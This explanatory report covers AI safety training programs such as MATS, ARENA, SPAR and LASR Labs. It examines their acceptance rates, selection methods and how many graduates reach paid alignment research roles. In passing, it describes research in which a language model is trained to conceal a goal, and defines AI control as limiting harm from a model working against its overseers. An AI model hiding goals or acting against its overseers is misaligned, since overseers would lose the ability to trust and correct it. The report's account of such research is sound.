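# How quickly graduates of AI safety training programs find paid alignment research work

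## What are the training programs, and what counts as a paid alignment research role?

AI safety training programs are fixed-term courses, mentorships and fellowships that prepare people to do research on the risks of advanced AI. They range from an eight-day bootcamp to four months of full-time supervised research, and at least one, MATS, can keep funding participants for up to another year. Many participants want a paid research job afterwards, and the programs publish figures on how many of their graduates work in the field. Those figures are hard to compare because a single percentage may include graduates with permanent posts at AI companies, graduates living on six-month stipends and graduates starting doctorates.

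### Alignment research and who pays for it

Technical alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Most of it is experimental. A researcher might train a language model to conceal a goal, then test whether a method of inspecting the model exposes it. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists the usual subjects, which include interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output people cannot easily check) and AI control (limiting the damage a model could do if it worked against its overseers). A more theoretical branch uses mathematics and philosophy. Research engineers, who build the software that runs the experiments, also count as alignment researchers. Several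 programs also train people for governance research, a neighboring field that studies how states and companies should manage AI.

Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI; nonprofits such as Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI; university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. MATS lists all of these among the places that have hired or taken in its alumni.

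Grantmakers fund many of the smaller organizations, and they fund the training as well. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records three grants totaling $1,008,127 for the second MATS cohort. Grantmakers can also pay researchers directly. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists $60,000 to Adam Shimi, a computer scientist with a recent doctorate, for a year of independent alignment research.

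### Four types of program

Skills courses teach techniques and leave most original research for later. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, most recently in October and November 2026 with about 30 places. Teaching assistants supervise participants, who work in pairs through set programming exercises on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, then spend a final week on a small project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers housing, food and travel. It calls itself "not a true entry-level" program and expects applicants to code well in Python and to know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Of the 26 people who finished its eighth round in June 2026, twelve held or were pursuing doctorates and eight arrived with some work or research experience in AI safety. ML4Good (2026) offers a similar course that lasts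 eight days and is free to participants.

Part-time projects let people try research without giving up a job or a degree. In SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, mentees work remotely on a mentor's project for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and required no research experience. Mentees range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, and mentors spend two to ten hours a week on the program. As of 2025, SPAR paid neither mentees nor mentors, but it funded computing for some projects.

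AI Safety Camp is similar in length and also online, but it builds a team around each project. The project lead needs research experience (a year of a doctorate is enough) and must put in at least ten hours a week. The other team members are often early-career newcomers testing whether the field suits them. When AI Safety Camp invited leads for its January–April 2026 round, it had no money for stipends.

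Full-time mentorships pay people to do research under an experienced supervisor. The most prominent is MATS, which is described below. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor, and every team writes and submits a paper within 13 weeks. It pays £15,000 toward living costs for the round that starts on January 11, 2027. LASR Labs recommends the program to people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year, and past participants include undergraduates and engineers with a decade at Google. The Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship is also paid and in person. It runs for ten weeks from January 18, 2027, with tracks in technical safety and governance. The Pivotal Research Fellowship in London and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley are also full-time paid mentorships.

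Lab-run fellowships are programs that AI companies run with their own staff as mentors. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* describes a four-month program in which company researchers propose projects and fellows choose among them. The work should end in something public, such as a paper. Cohorts were due to start in May and July 2026. Fellows are not regular employees, though the company later hires some of them.

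Lab-run fellowships and independent mentorships are less distinct than their names suggest. MATS's Autumn 2026 program included an "Anthropic Stream" in which Anthropic researchers pitched and supervised the projects. Fellows in that stream worked with Anthropic staff every week, but they were selected and paid through MATS and were still MATS fellows. This report counts graduates under the organization that runs their program.

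Some people also go through several programs in a row. Naci Cankaya, whom MATS features among its alumni, did research at SPAR and then at MATS, and now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. ARENA says its alumni have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, among other things. One program may therefore count a graduate as a success for entering another, and the same person can appear in both programs' statistics before earning a salary.

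### A MATS cohort from application to extension

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Candidates were paid to spend ten hours a week for six weeks explaining and extending existing alignment writing. Hubinger then judged their work and chose who would continue to SERI's two months of original research. The program is now independent, and its *Summer 2025* cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026 and reports 631 alumni.

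Applicants to the Empirical track of MATS's Winter 2027 cohort submit a general application by September 6, 2026. It includes some background, the names of two referees, two answers of 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass this stage take standardized tests of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test that takes three to five hours. Those who pass the tests choose among "streams", each a research agenda under one or more mentors. Mentors read the applications in October and early November, often hold interviews or set their own task, and rank the applicants they want to work with. Applicants also rank the streams. A matching process combines the two sets of rankings, and MATS sends offers by mid-November.

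Some streams add a trial phase before choosing participants. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates in the stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. About eight would go on to the in-person program, so about 24 people would get five weeks of training in a MATS stream without joining the summer cohort.

The engineer starts in Berkeley or London on January 19, 2027 and works 40 hours a week until April 10. How fellows get their projects depends on the stream. In the Anthropic stream of autumn 2026, fellows heard pitches, had about a week to try projects out, and began an assigned one in the second week. Other mentors set the topic or settle it in conversation. In its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS promises at least an hour with the mentor each week. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff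 member who helps them plan and get past obstacles. The engineer submits a research plan midway through. The program ends with a symposium, where fellows present their work, usually on posters, to people from the field. MATS pays this cohort a stipend of $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn, and provides housing, weekday meals, travel and a computing budget.

Most fellows continue into the extension, six to twelve more months of funded research with greater independence. It typically begins about two weeks after the main program. Fellows have to apply and need their mentor's endorsement. Reviewers also assess the research plan and final presentation without knowing whose they are. In recent cohorts MATS has accepted about 80% of applicants, and MATS (2026) reported that about 75% of all fellows continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, roughly 94% of fellows apply, so the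 extension is close to a normal second part of the program.

A MATS extension pays $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 over a full year. Although this resembles a salary, it is a stipend. MATS tells participants to regard the money for the main program as a private grant for independent research and education, and the extension likewise pays a person to continue a project without employing them. The length of the extension also affects how long fellows appear to take to find work. A fellow who finishes the main program in April 2027 and takes the full twelve-month extension could be on a stipend until late April 2028. If they start a job the next day, their wait is more than a year when counted from the end of the main program, but zero when counted from the end of the extension.

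### What counts as an outcome

In this report, a paid alignment research role is a salaried job, permanent or fixed-term, whose main work is technical AI safety research or research engineering. A one-year contract at a government institute qualifies, for example. Short contract work is a borderline case. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, for instance, left MATS to work as a contractor for METR, testing GPT-4 before its release. That was paid safety research, but it was less secure than what most people mean by finding a job.

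Counts of graduates in paid alignment research jobs often include other outcomes. Extension stipends and personal grants pay for research, but they end on a set date and nobody has hired the recipient. A doctoral place may come with funding and lead to a research job years later. Johannes Treutlein took part in MATS in summer 2022, started a doctorate at Berkeley afterwards, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. His placement could be dated to 2022 or 2024 depending on the definition, which changes his time to a first job by a year or more.

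Founders are hard to classify for another reason. Marius Hobbhahn came out of the winter 2022–23 cohort and now heads Apollo Research, a safety organization that has since hired other programs' graduates. He didn't fail to find work, but his case is weak evidence about the chances of someone who wants to be hired. Safety work outside research, such as policy, grantmaking or running programs, is also hard to classify. When LASR Labs reports how many alumni work in "AI safety/security", its examples include the EU AI Act office and Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Both may be excellent places to work on AI risk, but neither is an obvious place to do alignment research.

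A placement rate is the share of a stated group of graduates who hold a stated kind of position at a stated time. The same careers can therefore give different rates, depending on which graduates, positions and time are chosen. The table below shows an invented cohort of 20 graduates nine months after the main program ended. Each row adds one more kind of outcome to those already counted.

| Outcome | People | Total counted so far | Placement rate |
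|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent salaried research job | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| Fixed-term salaried research job | 2 | 7 | 35% |
| Extension stipend | 5 | 12 | 60% |
| Personal grant | 1 | 13 | 65% |
| Doctoral place | 2 | 15 | 75% |
| Founded an organization | 1 | 16 | 80% |
| Safety work outside research | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| None of these | 2 | 18 | 90% |

Under the definition above, the rate is 35%. A program that counted everyone "working in AI safety" could truthfully report 90%. The largest single part of the difference is the five people on extensions, whose funding the program itself arranges. One could also argue that these five are not looking for work yet and should be excluded, which would make the rate 7 out of 15, or 47%.

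The measurement date matters as much as the categories. By fifteen months, every extension in the same cohort has ended. If three of those five fellows have taken salaried research jobs, one has started a doctorate, one is still searching, and nobody else has moved, the narrow rate rises from 35% to 50% while the broad rate falls from 90% to 85%. A month after the program, if three quarters of the 20 were on extensions, as at MATS, the narrow rate could be at most 25%, because only five people would be free to hold a salaried job.

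Starting a job soon after a program also doesn't mean that the program led to it. On the last day of its eighth round, ARENA found that six of 26 participants had a full-time safety or alignment job lined up and would begin it within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, so counting them as a 23% placement rate would credit ARENA with jobs it may not have led to. Six other participants were in a hiring process, and two of them said the opening had come directly from being at ARENA and its shared London office.

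## How hard is it to get into a program?

The best-known full-time programs reject more than 90% of applicants. For summer 2026, MATS offered places to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7% (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*). Its advice page for candidates gives an acceptance rate of about 4–7%. The first figure comes from one of 31 analyses MATS (2026) made of its own selection data, which make it by far the best-documented program.

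Anthropic has published no applicant numbers for its fellowship, so the acceptance rate could be 1% or 10%. It planned only 10 to 15 places for the first cohort and now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

For other programs, there are only rough estimates. Pivotal, a London fellowship, estimates its own acceptance rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and calls rates below 5% very common. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to seven programs in one season, reports hearsay rates of about 18% for SPAR and about 1% for ERA:AI.

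### Acceptance rates by cohort

The table starts with the newest MATS cohorts. Applicant counts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26 come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The number of places for the first two of those cohorts comes from a recruitment notice, DMANET's *MATS Summer 2025 Applications Closing Soon!* (2025). Figures for winter 2023–24 come from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, and figures for summer 2023 come from a review by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. A dash marks a figure that is not public.

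| Program and cohort | Applicants | Offers or places | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2027 | — | — | — | Applications closed |
| MATS, Autumn 2026 | — | — | — | |
| MATS, Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% | Everyone who submitted the first form |
| MATS, Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | At least 117 offers | At least 9% | Completed applications |
| MATS, Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 fellows | 6.7% | Completed applications |
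| MATS, Winter 2024–25 | 878 | About 80–90 fellows | 9–10% | Completed applications |
| MATS, Summer 2024 | 1,184 | About 80–90 fellows | 7–8% | Completed applications |
| MATS, Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 accepted | 15% | |
| MATS, Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 accepted | 15% | Entry to the training phase; 60 went on to research |
| MATS, Summer 2022 | — | — | 33% | First cohort with open applications |
| Anthropic Fellows, since early 2025 | — | More than 200 fellows | — | All cohorts together |
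| Pivotal, about late 2025 | — | 38 places in 2025 | About 3.5% | The program's estimate |
| ERA:AI, early 2026 | — | — | About 1% | Hearsay |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | — | — | About 18% | Hearsay; part-time and remote |

Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, applications to MATS grew almost fivefold while offers grew by about 80%, so the acceptance rate fell. With only the 69 places it had in 2023, MATS would have had a 2026 rate of 3.1%, so the added places offset much of the growth in applications. Most of the fall came between winter 2023–24 and summer 2024, when applications nearly tripled and the rate roughly halved. Since then, summer cohorts have drawn more applicants than the winter cohorts next to them, perhaps because students are free, and have accepted a smaller share.

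The way applicants were counted may explain much of the apparent surge to 2,203 in summer 2026. For summer 2025, MATS reported accepting about 7% of people who completed every stage but 4.3% of those who submitted the first form. If the 98 fellows were 4.3% of those who submitted the first form, about 2,280 people did so that summer, slightly more than in summer 2026. By that measure, MATS may have become a little easier to get into between the two summers.

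The number of places depends on money and staff as well as on willing supervisors. According to MATS's account of how it chooses mentors, 87 prospective mentors for winter 2024–25 asked for a total of 223 participants, and MATS expected to take about 80. Its move to three cohorts a year adds places and shortens the wait before a rejected applicant can try again. Pivotal has grown proportionally faster, from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. A commenter on Pivotal's post offered a "rough guess" that acceptance rates across the field stayed largely constant over about two years because capacity kept up with interest. MATS's figures since summer 2024 fit that guess fairly well.

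### What each step tests

For summer 2026, a language model read MATS's general applications and removed people who clearly fell below a minimum standard; 90% passed. MATS also asked applicants to rank risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors later ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. ("Ranked" here means by at least one stream.)

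The next stage was the most selective. Language models graded the remaining applicants' materials against rubrics, and about 60% went no further. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, research skill made up 50% of the score for the empirical track, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Technical execution was itself 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The research score was then multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with excellent research skills but distant experience could therefore lose a fifth of the maximum total score before any mentor read the application.

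Coding tests check whether someone can write working software under time pressure. Until winter 2025–26, MATS used a test from the testing company CodeSignal. According to yeedrag, it rewarded code that is easy to change, because later tasks build on earlier ones. yeedrag found the LASR Labs test much harder. It had ten multiple-choice questions on machine learning, one algorithm problem and two machine-learning problems.

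Applicants with higher scores on the MATS coding test were more likely to be admitted, but those admitted with higher scores did not get better ratings from their mentors. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared three cohorts. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. Among people who got in, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in the three cohorts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Mentors rated only people who had been through selection, which weakens the evidence against coding tests because the data can't show how low scorers would have done if MATS had admitted many of them. The Winter 2025–26 figure in the table comes from the same analysis. It counts the 117 offers made to the 924 applicants with usable test scores, so the whole cohort had at least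 that many offers.

Mentor-specific questions test whether an applicant understands a particular research agenda and has ideas about it. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, yeedrag's account of the summer 2024 round, reports that ten of the first 18 mentors set questions, some needing a few sentences and others several hundred words. yeedrag spent 13 hours on these questions, more than three times as long as on the general form.

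Work trials most closely resemble the job. In the Astra Fellowship's five-hour assessment, applicants received a topic, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation. Some host organizations added written tasks. Neel Nanda uses a long task instead of interviews. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he defends the effort as a way to find the best applicants and "not just those who look good on paper." He then narrows the group further through an online trial phase. In winter 2023–24, ten of the 30 participants in that phase went on to the main program.

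Interviews vary widely between programs. yeedrag's half-hour interview with a Google DeepMind researcher began with a coding problem, then covered a research proposal from the application. ERA:AI first asked for recorded answers, with 30 seconds to think and five minutes to speak, then held an hour-long interview with many abstract questions about AI risk. yeedrag believes that about 20% of ERA:AI applicants reached the second round and 3% reached the last. The most detailed description of the Anthropic fellowship's interviews is an anonymous candidate's report on Glassdoor (2025). It is weak evidence because the candidate failed the first coding test and knew about the later rounds only from an email. Those rounds were a 55-minute exercise in plain Python, another on building things with language models, and a 15-minute research brainstorm.

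MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one. Much of that gap is probably due to the experience through which applicants got those referees. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, references of all kinds modestly predicted ranking.

Of the 804 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026, 519 got some interest, such as a work test or interview. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers. The other 63 went on a waiting list. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted, of whom 37% joined the stream they listed first.

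### Why the rates are hard to compare

Several programs can count the same person as an applicant. For example, yeedrag spent about 60 hours applying to SPAR, MATS, MARS (another part-time mentorship), Astra, ERA:AI, LASR Labs and an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Adding up applications across the field would therefore greatly overstate the number of people trying to enter it, though nobody has published how many applicants overlap. One person can also receive several offers. yeedrag received three, accepted Astra's and withdrew from LASR Labs before the final interview.

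The length of the application form also affects the acceptance rate. MATS shortened its form for summer 2026 so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. A short form should attract people who would never have written several essays, and many of them will have weak applications. The acceptance rate then falls even though nobody's chances have changed. Rocket and colleagues chose a demanding process for winter 2023–24. They argued that it separated the strongest candidates more reliably, and accepted that it would deter some promising people. A 15% rate after that process and a 5.7% rate after a short form come from very different groups of applicants.

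A program's average also hides wide differences inside it. Acceptance rates by mentor ran from 2.6% to 33% in winter 2023–24. The summer before, they ran from 0% to 31%, because one mentor found nobody who met the standard. In summer 2026, 6.4% of people who selected MATS's empirical track received an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. (Applicants could select several tracks, so the same offer can count in more than one.)

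### What an acceptance rate means for one applicant

If someone applies to three programs that each accept 5% of applicants, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Under the same assumptions, twenty applications would give a 64% chance, which makes applying repeatedly look like a reliable plan.

In practice, admission decisions are correlated, because programs look for similar qualities and sometimes use the same evidence. Astra, for instance, reuses the coding score and references that an applicant submitted to MATS, so a lukewarm reference will count against the applicant at both.

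For example, in an invented pool of 100 applicants, 10 are strong and have a 41% chance at each program, while the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average is still 5%, since 10 × 0.41 + 90 × 0.01 = 5 expected offers per program. After three applications, a strong applicant has a 79% chance of at least one offer and everyone else has a 3% chance. Across the whole pool the figure is 10.6%, down from 14%, because some strong applicants get more than one offer. No applicant in the pool actually has a 5% chance at one program or a 10.6% chance across three. Pivotal similarly tells readers that their own chance may be higher than its base rate, though for most of this invented pool it would be lower.

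As in the invented pool, MATS applicants who applied to more streams did better. Mentors ranked 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams and 29.5% of those who applied to between 16 and 20. Strong candidates also applied more widely, and MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* concludes that the number of streams makes little difference once quality is taken into account. The statistics support this less clearly, because in the model that included both, the number of streams had a larger standardized coefficient (0.28) than the quality score (0.19). Applying to several mentors may well help, but the quality score surely misses some of what mentors care about, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

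Luck also plays a large part in selection. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. If reviewers can't predict performance well, two careful programs will often disagree about the same person. yeedrag had a perfect coding score but got no offer from MATS, while ERA:AI, whose rumored acceptance rate is much lower, did make an offer. SPAR had at first rejected yeedrag by mistake, and the error was discovered only because two mentors asked what had happened.

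### Who gets in, and what rejected applicants do next

Accepted participants usually have some research or engineering experience, but they don't need a doctorate. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 28% had or were pursuing a doctorate, 30% had or were pursuing a master's degree, 38% had a bachelor's degree or were still in college, and 3% had never attended college. Almost half were students. The summer 2023 cohort was similar, with 23% at doctoral level. Applicants have become more qualified since then. The share of MATS applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26.

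Anthropic tells candidates that they don't need a doctorate, publications or prior machine-learning experience, and says that fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. The typical fellow may have more than this minimum, but Anthropic hasn't published fellows' usual backgrounds. One successful early-career applicant, yeedrag, had a first-author conference paper outside AI safety, an internship testing AI systems for weaknesses, and a place at SPAR. Neither of yeedrag's referees worked at an AI safety organization.

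Courses alone seem to help applicants little. Among summer 2026 applicants to MATS, the number of kinds of AI safety activity they listed was barely better than chance at predicting whether a mentor would rank them. Years of involvement was only slightly better. Both measures are crude, since a serious research project and a weekend course can each add one to the total. Even so, the contrast with the figures on referees suggests that mentors value work that someone in the field has seen, and MATS advises candidates to publish their research findings.

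About 26% of the summer 2026 pool had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants had higher quality scores, so most of their advantage came before the mentors saw them. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. Some returning applicants had presumably improved since they last applied. Those who came close the first time may also have been more likely to reapply than weaker candidates. The data can't separate these explanations.

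Little is known about rejected applicants who don't return. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes directing rejected applicants to programs that suit their current experience, and groups programs by how prepared applicants should be. MATS, Astra and the Anthropic fellowship are in the most competitive group, and SPAR, ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal are in the next one down. MATS similarly recommends SPAR for research experience, and ARENA or ML4Good for technical skills. Programs in the second group can still be hard to get into, since Pivotal's estimated acceptance rate is 3.5%.

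The closest available data on what applicants would do without a program comes from people who were accepted. When Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they would have done without MATS, 24% expected to do alignment research alone, 21% expected to work at a technology company outside the field, and 13% expected to do alignment research with a different mentor. Rejected applicants may have had fewer options than accepted ones, a difference that also matters when programs compare their graduates with everyone else.

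## Where do graduates of MATS and other independent programs end up?

According to MATS, 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The share with salaried alignment research jobs is much smaller. In a 2024 survey, 49% of the alumni who replied were working or interning on alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. There is less evidence on other programs. ARENA has counted jobs at the end of some of its courses, an outside evaluator has studied AI Safety Camp, and one researcher has traced alumni of nine fellowships through LinkedIn.

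### What early MATS alumni were doing in 2024

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. By then, the first graduates had been out of the program for about two years and the latest for less than one.

About 35 people (49%) described their current work as "Working/interning on AI alignment/control", and 21 (29%) as "Conducting alignment research independently". One person (1.4%) chose AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. The remaining fifth did other things, which MATS didn't break down. One alumnus was a postdoctoral researcher in another subject who thought about alignment in their spare time.

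The 49% is too high as an estimate of salaried alignment jobs because it includes interns. It may also include doctoral students and founders. MATS quotes one respondent in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and another who was co-founding a for-profit safety company, but doesn't say which category either chose.

The survey's questions about job applications offer a rough check. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If that rate held for everyone who got past the first round, about 35% of all respondents had accepted a job. That figure isn't exact either, because an accepted job could be outside alignment and an organization could hire someone without formal interviews. Still, between a third and a half of respondents probably had salaried alignment work. The share among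 all 157 alumni may be lower, since people with good news may be more willing to answer a survey.

Independent researchers usually live on grants, and not all of them chose this over a job. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and had found short-term grants too stressful. 39% of all respondents said job recommendations would help them. Publishing was more common than employment, with 68% having published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers.

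Some alumni said they had founded organizations, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, but MATS didn't report what share of these cohorts had done so.

MATS first reported that 7% of alumni were working on AI capabilities, then corrected the figure to 1.4% after finding that it had included people from outside the four cohorts and people who replied late. Three alumni of those cohorts had chosen the capabilities category, but two of them answered only in September 2024. Including them would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because the count would still exclude other late replies. In an earlier post, MATS put the share at 3.7% and mentioned an alumnus who joined a capabilities team at an AI company, then moved to safety projects as soon as they could.

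All these figures are low, but they depend on how people describe their own jobs. Two of the three alumni worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining". The third was working on safety-related startups at an incubator. MATS told a reader that alumni on the safety teams of AI companies generally chose the alignment category, and that some chose both. The 1.4% therefore doesn't measure the share of alumni who work at companies building frontier AI.

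### Five months after a MATS extension

MATS's most detailed breakdown of outcomes covers a much smaller group. After the winter 2023–24 program, 50 fellows applied for a four-month extension and MATS accepted 36 of them. The extension ended on July 25, 2024. About five months later, MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 through surveys and interviews, and got these results:

- 6 people (33%) were doing independent research.
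- 4 (22%) were pursuing doctorates.
- 3 (17%) had not found employment.
- 1 (6%) worked at a technical safety organization.
- 1 (6%) was building skills in industry, outside AI safety.

These categories account for 15 of the 18. Elsewhere in the retrospective, MATS says that about 17% (three people) had found work at established organizations and that one person had co-founded a new one, Decode Research. If the person at the technical safety organization is one of those three, the total is 18. On that reading, one to three people (6–17%) had salaried safety jobs.

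MATS also reports that 61% of the group worked full-time on AI safety and that another 22% did some safety-related work. Both sets of figures can be true, because a grant-funded researcher or a doctoral student can work on safety full-time. But the 61% is at least three times the hiring rate.

About 43% of the 16 fellows who filled in a survey near the end of the extension named joining an existing safety organization as their first choice, so the low number of jobs doesn't show that most fellows had wanted to stay independent. Many hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned on such a job and got it. One person did join one, in a technical role outside safety. Plans for academia worked out better, and two people entered or continued the doctorates they had named as their first choice.

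MATS called the three unemployed alumni a "partial failure" of its support for people leaving the program. It counted any paid position in a company, university or other program as employment, so these three had gone about five months without one. According to MATS, people in this situation tended to lack a backup plan, found it hard to move from supervised research into industry, or needed more technical skill and research experience. Fellows from outside the United States also worried about visas. MATS proposed career coaching during the extension and earlier help for people at risk.

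The results for this group probably understate how well the whole winter cohort did. Anyone who took a job straight after the main program would have had little reason to apply for an extension, so the follow-up would have missed them. The sample is also so small that each person changes the result by almost six percentage points. The follow-up is better evidence about what people do after an extension than about what MATS graduates do in general.

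### MATS figures since 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, from its first cohort through the summer 2025 cohort and its extension. MATS doesn't say how many people it contacted, but if it contacted all 446 fellows it had counted by the end of that year, 28% replied.

The employment figures in the MATS survey are unusable, although it should be the best source on where alumni work. MATS published a table for 106 respondents whose latest cohort was summer 2023 or later. Converting the percentages for each cohort back into people gives about 101 respondents at AI safety organizations and 86 at frontier AI companies. The summary of the same analysis gives the share at AI safety organizations as 50–80% or more. Even if a company such as Anthropic counts under both headings, the numbers are implausible. For example, all 18 respondents from the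 summer 2025 extension are listed as working at frontier companies when MATS was presumably paying them stipends. The most likely explanation is a mistake in coding the answers.

Other figures in the table look more believable. About 46% of the 106 respondents had received funding after MATS. The share was 90% for summer 2023 and about 20% for the summer 2025 cohort and its extension, who had had little time to apply. MATS also counted missing answers as "no", which lowers the rates. Just under two thirds of respondents reported a publication since the program. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

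MATS's best-known placement figure is that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It gave this figure when advertising its summer 2026 program, and added that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. Both rates cover only alumni who graduated before 2025, according to another MATS notice for the same program, although the advertisement gave them next to the total of 446 fellows. Subtracting the two most recent cohorts from 446 leaves roughly 260 people, of whom about 210 would be working in safety or security and about 26 would have co-founded startups that were still active.

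Counting only people who graduated before 2025 is sensible because it gives everyone about a year or more to find a position. But the 80% figure doesn't separate employees from independent researchers, or technical research from policy. In the 2024 survey, jobs, internships and independent research added up to 78%, close to the newer 80%. If the mix stayed the same, about half of the pre-2025 alumni had a job or internship in the field, but MATS hasn't published the breakdown needed to check this.

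The newest figure is the 75% on MATS's website, which covers 631 participants and dates from August 2026 or later. The fall from 80% doesn't necessarily mean that graduates are doing worse, because MATS no longer limits the figure to people who left before a certain year. Nearly 30% of the 631 have been added since the total stood at 446, and many of them had only just finished or were still on extensions. MATS doesn't say whether it counts extensions as work in the field, which would raise the rate, or leaves them out, which would lower it.

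### ARENA and AI Safety Camp

ARENA's course is short and many participants expect to need further training, so its results are not directly comparable with those of other programs. After its fourth round, ARENA reported that 4 of 33 participants (12%) had moved straight into AI safety roles and 24 (73%) were actively pursuing them. Two had decided against working in the field.

The 73% describes what people intended to do, and someone who pursued a safety role for a month would count the same as someone who pursued one for three years. After participants said the fourth round had ended rather abruptly, ARENA added career support to the final week of the fifth. This included talks by people from Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and conversations with ARENA alumni working in the field. The support may have helped some participants find work, but it doesn't show how many did.

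*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research, estimates that 5–10% of the camp's participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The estimate is based on survey answers and data on participants' later careers. Because the camp is short and introduces newcomers to the field, Arb Research concluded that the camp's main contribution was to produce researchers who otherwise wouldn't have joined.

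This outside evaluation was not fully independent. The camp's organizers commissioned it, Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp, and both the directors and the organizers could comment on a draft, though Holton carried out the investigation independently. These ties would be more concerning if the result were flattering, but a rate of 5–10% is modest next to what other programs advertise. At that rate, a camp with 100 participants might still produce five to ten researchers, which could be a good result for a part-time online program.

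There are no usable placement rates for Astra, Pivotal or SPAR. LASR Labs reports only a broad count of alumni, from which we can't calculate a rate for research jobs. The only figures that cover Pivotal come from a dataset that pools it with eight other programs.

### Nine fellowships traced through LinkedIn

Christopher Clay's *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?* covers 647 people who listed at least one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. MATS accounts for 218 of them, GovAI (an AI governance research institute) for 118, ERA:AI for 84 and Pivotal for 67. The rest came from Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. Clay found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

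That result agrees with MATS's own figure, and Clay has no program to promote. But Clay produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgment to decide who worked in AI safety, and therefore calls it "directional." The dataset also mixes very different careers. Talos and Tarbell focus on placing people in jobs, and several of the other programs train people for governance, so the 80% doesn't show what share of graduates work in technical research.

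The data is also incomplete. Clay estimates that the profiles represent a third to a half of all alumni, because many people don't list their fellowship. A reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni when Clay had found 218. The reader thought people who had left the field were the most likely to have dropped MATS from their profiles, which would mean the true rate is lower than 80%. Some senior people may also leave the fellowship off, which would have the opposite effect.

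### The rates side by side

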